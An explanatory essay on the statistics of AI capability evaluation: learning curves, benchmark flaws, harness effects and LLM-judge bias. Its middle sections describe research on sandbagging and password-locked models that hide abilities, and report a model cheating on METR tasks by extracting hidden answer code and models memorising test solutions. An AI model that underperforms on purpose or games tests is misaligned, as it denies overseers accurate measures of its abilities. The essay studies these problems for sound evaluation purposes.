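The agent in the second row finishes the whole game but scores lower than one that gets stuck after level 3. This ranking is wrong for someone who cares only about the final result, but it may be right for someone who wants to know how quickly an agent works out an unfamiliar game.

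The rule has the same form as sample complexity, with actions in place of training examples. But action efficiency only approximates learning efficiency, because the score doesn't separate actions used to explore a game from actions used to carry out a plan. Suppose a level takes 8 actions once the player knows the rules, the human baseline is 10, and an agent takes 20. The person used 2 actions to explore and the agent used 12, and the agent scores 25%. If another level takes 80 actions once the player knows the rules, with a baseline of 82 and an agent that takes 92, the person and the agent again used 2 and 12 actions to explore, but the agent scores 79%.

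The score also leaves out most of what Chollet wanted to control for. Its only control for what the agent learned before the test is that the games are new. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't count internal computation. An agent may reason for hours between two moves without losing a point, so two agents with the same score can use vastly different amounts of computation.

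*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares definitions of artificial general intelligence. It finds that a definition based on performance risks being so loose that existing systems already satisfy it, while one based on Chollet's idea risks measuring aptitude for a particular class of puzzle. Neither objection affects the ordinary choice between two assistants for a known job, where the right score to use is the one at the buyer's own $s$. Efficiency matters when the buyer's tasks are new to the model, because the buyer then has to pay for the examples.

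### What a few training examples can reveal

A safety evaluator is in a different position from a buyer, because a model with a low zero-shot score may still have an ability that a little fine-tuning would bring out. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) tested how many training examples it takes to bring out an ability the model is known to have.

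The researchers deliberately hid abilities in models. For programming, they trained a model with 7 billion parameters to write good code when the input contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the full ability by fine-tuning without the password. They did the same for mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and the multiple-choice questions of MMLU.

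On tasks that require a long answer, one good training example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while MMLU took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a long answer carries more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise. For MMLU, they had also trained the locked model to answer poorly even when the prompt included a correctly solved example. A few hundred training examples therefore revealed an ability that the model had been trained not to show after such a prompt. This is strong evidence against treating $s$ and $m$ as interchangeable in safety tests.

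When the examples came from a weaker model and were often wrong, the recovered performance stayed below the model's true level however many examples there were. An evaluator who saw performance level off might wrongly conclude that the model had reached its limit. This risk is greatest when the ability being tested exceeds that of the people who write the examples. Greenblatt and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which requires someone to recognise good answers but not to write them, could still recover most of the ability if the poor examples weren't too poor.

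Later work on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, makes these results look somewhat optimistic. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) also had success with training, but warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning. It used ten models, which it describes as too few for statistical guarantees. Even a perfect record on ten independent models would be compatible with missing up to 26% of cases. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) uses the model's internal activations to recover hidden abilities from about 40 pairs of honest and sandbagged responses, so how much data is required depends on the method as well as the model.

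A capability report that includes a short learning curve should therefore also state where the examples came from and how the evaluator used them.

### What a fair plot holds fixed

Every point on the plot should use the same test questions, so that the evaluator can compare two values of $s$, or prompting with fine-tuning, question by question. The instruction should also stay the same for every number of examples, including zero. In the LAMBADA results, the format changed along with the number of examples, and no analysis of the scores can separate the two effects.

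The choice of examples needs more care, because evaluators often draw one random set and use it for every question. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* describes this as the usual practice in many-shot work. An unlucky set then affects all $n$ questions at once. Let $\sigma_d$ be the standard deviation of the true score from one set of examples to another, and $p$ the average accuracy. For a single set, the standard error is approximately

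$$SE=\sqrt{\sigma_d^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If $\sigma_d$ is 3 points and accuracy is 80%, a test of 1,000 questions has a standard error of 3.3 points, but the usual formula gives 1.3. With 10,000 questions, the standard error is still 3.0. Averaging over ten sets of examples on the original 1,000 questions reduces it to 1.6 at most, because $\sigma_d^2$ is then divided by ten. Brown and colleagues avoided the problem by drawing new examples for every question. Their average is sound, but it doesn't show how much worse a user might do with one unlucky set.

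*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) has a nearly ideal design. It tests 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 prompt examples with the same instruction. For each number above zero, it uses ten fixed sets of examples and gives each set to all the questions. It balances the labels within a set where possible, so that a model can't gain just by learning which answer is more common. It reports the mean and standard deviation over the ten sets. The standard deviation also includes some randomness from generating the answers, but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions, which needs its own standard error.

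A random draw of in-context examples includes their order. Five examples have 120 possible orders, and Perez and colleagues could cover all of them. Sixteen have about 21 trillion, so an evaluator can only sample them. Building each larger set by adding to a smaller one also helps, because the change in results from 8 examples to 16 then reflects the extra 8 rather than an entirely new selection.

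The horizontal axis should count every labelled example, including those used to choose prompts and settings. If the plot also has a curve for fine-tuning, both methods should draw on the same examples and have the same amount of data for tuning.

Fine-tuning and prompting can use different amounts of computation on the same examples. Fine-tuning processes the examples many times but is done only once, while a prompted model processes them again with every request. A training pass takes roughly three times as much computation as reading the same text, so 40 passes, as in the study by Mosbach and colleagues, take about as much as 120 readings. After about 120 requests, prompting has used more computation than fine-tuning. If the examples never change, the software can store the results of reading them and avoid most of the repeated computation. The evaluator should report the number of requests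 and whether the software stored these results, since either can change which method uses less computation.

An evaluator can't hold pretraining fixed for a finished model. Inventing tasks for the test helps, which is why Lampinen and colleagues used nonsense words. But in a preliminary experiment, replacing celebrities' names with nonsense made the model worse at using the facts in its prompt. So material unfamiliar enough to rule out prior exposure can also make the task harder, and the curve will reflect both effects.

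## Whether sampling error is the error that matters

A standard error leaves out any mistake that would recur every time the evaluator repeated the test. If one in ten reference answers is wrong, a model that answers those questions correctly is marked wrong every time, and adding more questions of the same quality doesn't reduce this error. Someone can therefore accept all of Miller's formulas and still object that the sampling error that error bars measure is smaller than the error from flaws in the test.

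Let $b$ be the systematic error, the distance between a test's average score over many repetitions and the target quantity. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the score on one question, the typical total error (the square root of the average squared error) is

$$\sqrt{b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

Here are the values for a test with an average score of 80% and a systematic error of 5 points.

| Test questions ($n$) | Standard error | Total error | 95% intervals that contain the true value |
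|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 5.0 points | 7.1 points | roughly 80% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 5.2 points | 2% to 3% |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | 5.0 points | almost none |

The sampling error and the systematic error are equal when $n = \sigma^2/b^2$, which is 64 questions for a systematic error of 5 points and 1,600 for an error of 1 point. Beyond that size, adding questions mostly narrows the interval around the wrong value, so the largest test in the table has by far the worst coverage.

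### Flawed questions

SWE-bench Verified grades a model's fix for a real software problem by running tests that the model can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. The engineers found that 59.4% had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. Some tests required a particular function name that wasn't in the problem description, and others checked for features that weren't described there. OpenAI picked these 138 because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 runs, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the other 362.

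OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended as a replacement. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of those to be broken, while human engineers counted 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post about a separate audit of the whole set, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. The two estimates differ in scope because OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests were too lenient.

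The research organisation Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In May 2026, a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* says this version addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

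| Benchmark | Flawed questions | Share of the benchmark | Standard error from sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | about 82 of 500, with only 138 audited | at least 16% | 1.8 points at the top score of 80.9% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 200 to 249 of 731 | 27% to 34% | 1.5 points at the top score of 80.3% |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | 128 of 300 | 43% | at most 3.0 points on the 285 private problems now in use |
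| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 19 of 50 | 38% | at most 7.8 points on the 41 private problems now in use |

The shares in the third column are not values of $b$. Let $f$ be the share of flawed questions, $v$ a model's pass rate on the sound questions and $w$ its pass rate on the flawed ones. The score is $(1-f)v+fw$, so as an estimate of $v$ its error is

$$b = f(w-v)$$

If the model that scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro passes 90% of the sound tasks, then with $f=0.3$ it must pass about 58% of the broken ones, and its score is about 10 points too low. If it passes 80.3% of both, the score has no systematic error. The score could also be too high, because lenient tests accept incomplete fixes and a model may have seen the solution in training. Counting the broken tasks doesn't show which case applies, so an auditor also has to rescore the models on the sound tasks.

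Training on test problems seems to have affected scores on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and OpenAI took this as a sign that the model had seen them before. Those problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the 6.0 points by which the benchmark's best score had risen in the previous six months.

### One model, several scores

The score can also depend on the software that connects the model to the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with one set-up and 99.9% with another. In the Standard set-up, which is the same for every developer's models, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI built for this purpose. The two headline scores also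 differ in reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons, so the full results give a fairer comparison.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
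| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |

Both set-ups used the same collection of games, so an easier draw of games can't explain the gaps.

OpenAI had objected to the Standard set-up in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the 25 public games with the official software and 38.3% when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and condense its history. OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but its argument is reasonable, since it uses these settings in its own products. ARC Prize replies that the two set-ups answer different questions. The Standard set-up compares models under identical conditions, while OpenAI's measures what a model can do with its developer's tools. Each score is valid for its own question but not for the other.

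How to score cheating was the choice that most affected METR's time horizon estimate. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
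| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The interval in the first row depends on that row's scoring rule, and the estimate in the last row is nearly seven times that interval's upper limit. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure makes the horizon too short if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly, and counting every one as a success makes it too long if the model couldn't have solved some of them. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval for that method extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

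### Judges that prefer one model

When tasks have no single right answer, evaluators often use a language model to grade the responses. If this judge scores one model's style more favourably, the comparison is biased, and adding more questions won't remove the bias. If it scores every model too low by the same amount, the differences between models are unaffected.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this by having nine judges score up to 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompts) on a scale from 0 to 5. Let $G$ be the number of judges. With one judgment per answer, the error variance of a system's average score, relative to the other systems, is

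$$\frac{\sigma_J^2}{G}+\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_R^2}{nG}$$

Here $\sigma_J^2$ measures how much judges disagree about the systems' relative quality, $\sigma_Q^2$ how much the systems' relative performance varies between questions, and $\sigma_R^2$ the remaining variation. The first term doesn't contain $n$. The table gives the smallest difference between two systems that would be statistically significant on MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 open-ended questions. The figures for unlimited questions and for two judges are calculated from Anand's published results.

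| Questions | Judges | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 80 | 1 | 0.54 |
| no limit | 1 | 0.47 |
| 30 | 2 | 0.48 |
| 80 | 2 | 0.40 |

Adding a second judge on 30 questions therefore helps about as much as using unlimited questions with one judge. Anand calls these "minimum detectable differences", but he calculates them with a multiplier of 1.96 instead of Miller's 2.80, so the power is only about 50%. He also collected 17 improvements on MT-Bench from published papers. Converted to the same scale, they had a median of 0.17, and all were smaller than 0.54.

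That comparison is somewhat harsh, because Anand's nine judges include an outdated model and one he chose for being weak. Disagreement between judges was much smaller, relative to the real differences between systems, when he used only the six current judges or replaced his general scoring instructions with MT-Bench's own. As with questions, whether to include $\sigma_J^2$ depends on the claim. Someone can leave it out when claiming only that a particular judge prefers model A, but not when claiming that A writes better answers.

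Judges agreed much more closely when Anand asked which of two answers was better. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second, which is larger than the median improvement of 7.0 points in 53 published comparisons of this kind. The advantage of coming first varied between systems and reached 25 points for one of them, so putting every system first wouldn't cancel it. Some of that variation is probably noise, since each system answered only about 20 questions. Running every comparison in both orders removes the bias but doubles the number of judgments.

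Researchers often defend an LLM judge by showing that it agrees with people. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested this defence in simulations with deliberately biased judges. For ratings from 1 to 5, false positives were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually describe as almost perfect. This is probably because a judge with little random error gives narrow intervals, so even a small bias towards one system looks significant. The simulations show that false positives can occur despite high agreement, but they don't measure how often this happens in real studies.

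Arawjo's remedy is to have people score a random subset of the answers, measure how far the judge's scores differ from theirs, and correct the full results accordingly. In an artificial example, the scores from a judge that rewarded length showed no benefit from instructions to write plainly, although their agreement with human scores was 0.83. With 15 human scores for each version, the correction changed the estimated benefit from −0.08 to 1.43 points out of 25, compared with a true benefit of 1.5.

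The human scores then limit the precision. If people score $n_h$ of the $n$ answers, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's scores and theirs, the corrected result is as precise as one based on

$$\frac{n_h}{1-\rho^2(1-n_h/n)}$$

human scores alone. With 50 human scores, 1,000 answers and $\rho^2=0.4$, that is 81. With unlimited answers it is still only 83.

### What cancels in a comparison

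These examples are weaker evidence against error bars for claims that one model is better than another. If the scores of models A and B have systematic errors $b_A$ and $b_B$, their difference has a systematic error of only $b_A-b_B$. In a paired comparison, an error that lowers both scores by 5 points doesn't change the difference.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), for example, says the corrected version of FrontierMath shows a significant increase in AI's mathematical ability. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's posts, reports that scores rose while rankings stayed broadly similar. The old scores were therefore a poor measure of the share of problems a model could solve, though still reasonable for ranking models.

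Even when the errors cancel, flawed questions shrink the measured difference between two models. If 30% of the questions are flawed and both models fail all of them, a 10-point difference on the sound questions becomes a 7-point difference in the overall scores. A test of 1,000 questions is then about as useful for comparing the models as one with 700 sound questions.

Errors that affect one model more than the other don't cancel out when the two are compared. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which publishes model rankings, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated ARC-AGI-3 comparison put Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although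 Sol's score came from the Standard set-up and Astra's did not. With both models on that set-up, Astra leads by 55 points instead of 92. The lead is still enormous, but more than a third of the publicised gap came from the mismatch.

Evaluators also need error bars to find systematic errors. Suppose an evaluator suspects a model has memorised an old test, and compares 200 old questions with 200 new ones of equal difficulty. If the scores are near 80%, the difference has a standard error of 4 points, so the evaluator couldn't distinguish a 5-point effect of memorisation from chance. The evaluator would need about 1,000 questions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting it. OpenAI's 25-point gain on ARC-AGI-3 is also less certain than it looks, because it comes from only 25 games. If the two scores are treated as independent, the gain has a standard error of up to 12 points. A paired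 analysis of the individual games would probably reduce this, but an evaluator using 25 games could still easily miss a set-up effect of 10 points.

Evaluators can measure some systematic errors by varying the choice that causes them. If a result depends on the wording of the prompt, they can try ten reasonable wordings and include the variation between them in the standard error. This makes sense when no particular wording matters, but less so for the two ARC-AGI-3 set-ups, because a user will have one or the other and an average of 81% describes neither. ARC Prize has decided to report both, with labels. Varying the set-up also can't reveal a wrong reference answer, because the answer stays wrong in every run.

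The critics are therefore right about most absolute claims from large tests, such as "this model can fix 80% of software problems", and about comparisons of models tested under different conditions, but the statisticians are right about close comparisons under the same conditions and about small tests generally. For example, on the 41 private problems in FrontierMath's Tier 4, the standard error can be nearly 8 points even if none of the problems has errors.

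### Questions, attempts or checks

An evaluator with a fixed budget can reduce either kind of error, but not with the same purchase. Suppose that obtaining a question costs $q$ and each attempt costs $a$. For a claim about a wider population of questions, the number of attempts per question that gives the smallest standard error is

$$K=\sqrt{\frac{q}{a}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}}$$

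where $\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]$ is again the variance due to luck and $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ the variance due to difficulty. If a question costs 50 times as much as an attempt, the best $K$ is 10 in Miller's case of evenly spread difficulty, but only about 4 on the LeetCode problems, where luck mattered less.

The best number of judges follows a similar rule. For a total of $C$ judgments, it is about $\sqrt{C\sigma_J^2/\sigma_Q^2}$, so quadrupling the judgments should double both the number of judges and the number of questions. For MT-Bench, Anand finds that 120 judgments are best split as 4 judges on 30 questions, and 1,080 as 10 judges on 108 questions. Repeating a judgment was never worthwhile. His calculation leaves out the cost of writing questions and generating answers. Including it would favour more judges and fewer questions.

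Whether to pay for checking questions depends on the claim the evaluator wants to make. Suppose an evaluator has $20,000 to compare models A and B. Each attempt at a question costs $5, and having engineers check a question costs $90. The evaluator can test both models on 2,000 unchecked questions or 200 checked ones. One question in ten is flawed, so checking leaves 180 sound questions. On sound questions, A scores 79% and B scores 76%, and the two models get different results on 15% of them.

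| Claim | Total error, 2,000 unchecked questions | Total error, 180 checked questions |
|---|---|---|
| A's score, if A fails every flawed question | 8.0 points | 3.0 points |
| A's lead over B, if both fail every flawed question | 0.9 points | 2.9 points |
| A's lead over B, if A passes half the flawed questions and B passes none | 4.8 points | 2.9 points |

Money is better spent on checking questions for flaws when estimating A's own score, or when comparing the models if only A benefits from the flaws, perhaps because it has memorised some of the solutions. When the flaws lower both models' scores equally, the money is better spent on more questions. The evaluator doesn't know in advance which row applies, so it makes sense to check a small random sample before committing the rest of the budget. If none of 50 randomly chosen questions is flawed, the flawed share is below about 6% with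 95% confidence, by the rule of three. If several are flawed, the evaluator can compare how often the two models pass them.

A filter can reduce the work of a full check. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 flagged tasks, which took 1,430 reviews instead of the 3,655 needed for the whole set. But a filter can also miss some kinds of flaws. The SWE-bench Verified audit covered only problems that a model often failed, which helps to find tests that reject correct solutions but is a poor way to find tests that accept wrong ones. Removing only the flawed questions that models fail will raise every score. On SWE-bench Pro, the engineers named overly lenient tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks. The random sample should therefore include questions that the models passed, along with the transcripts showing how they passed.
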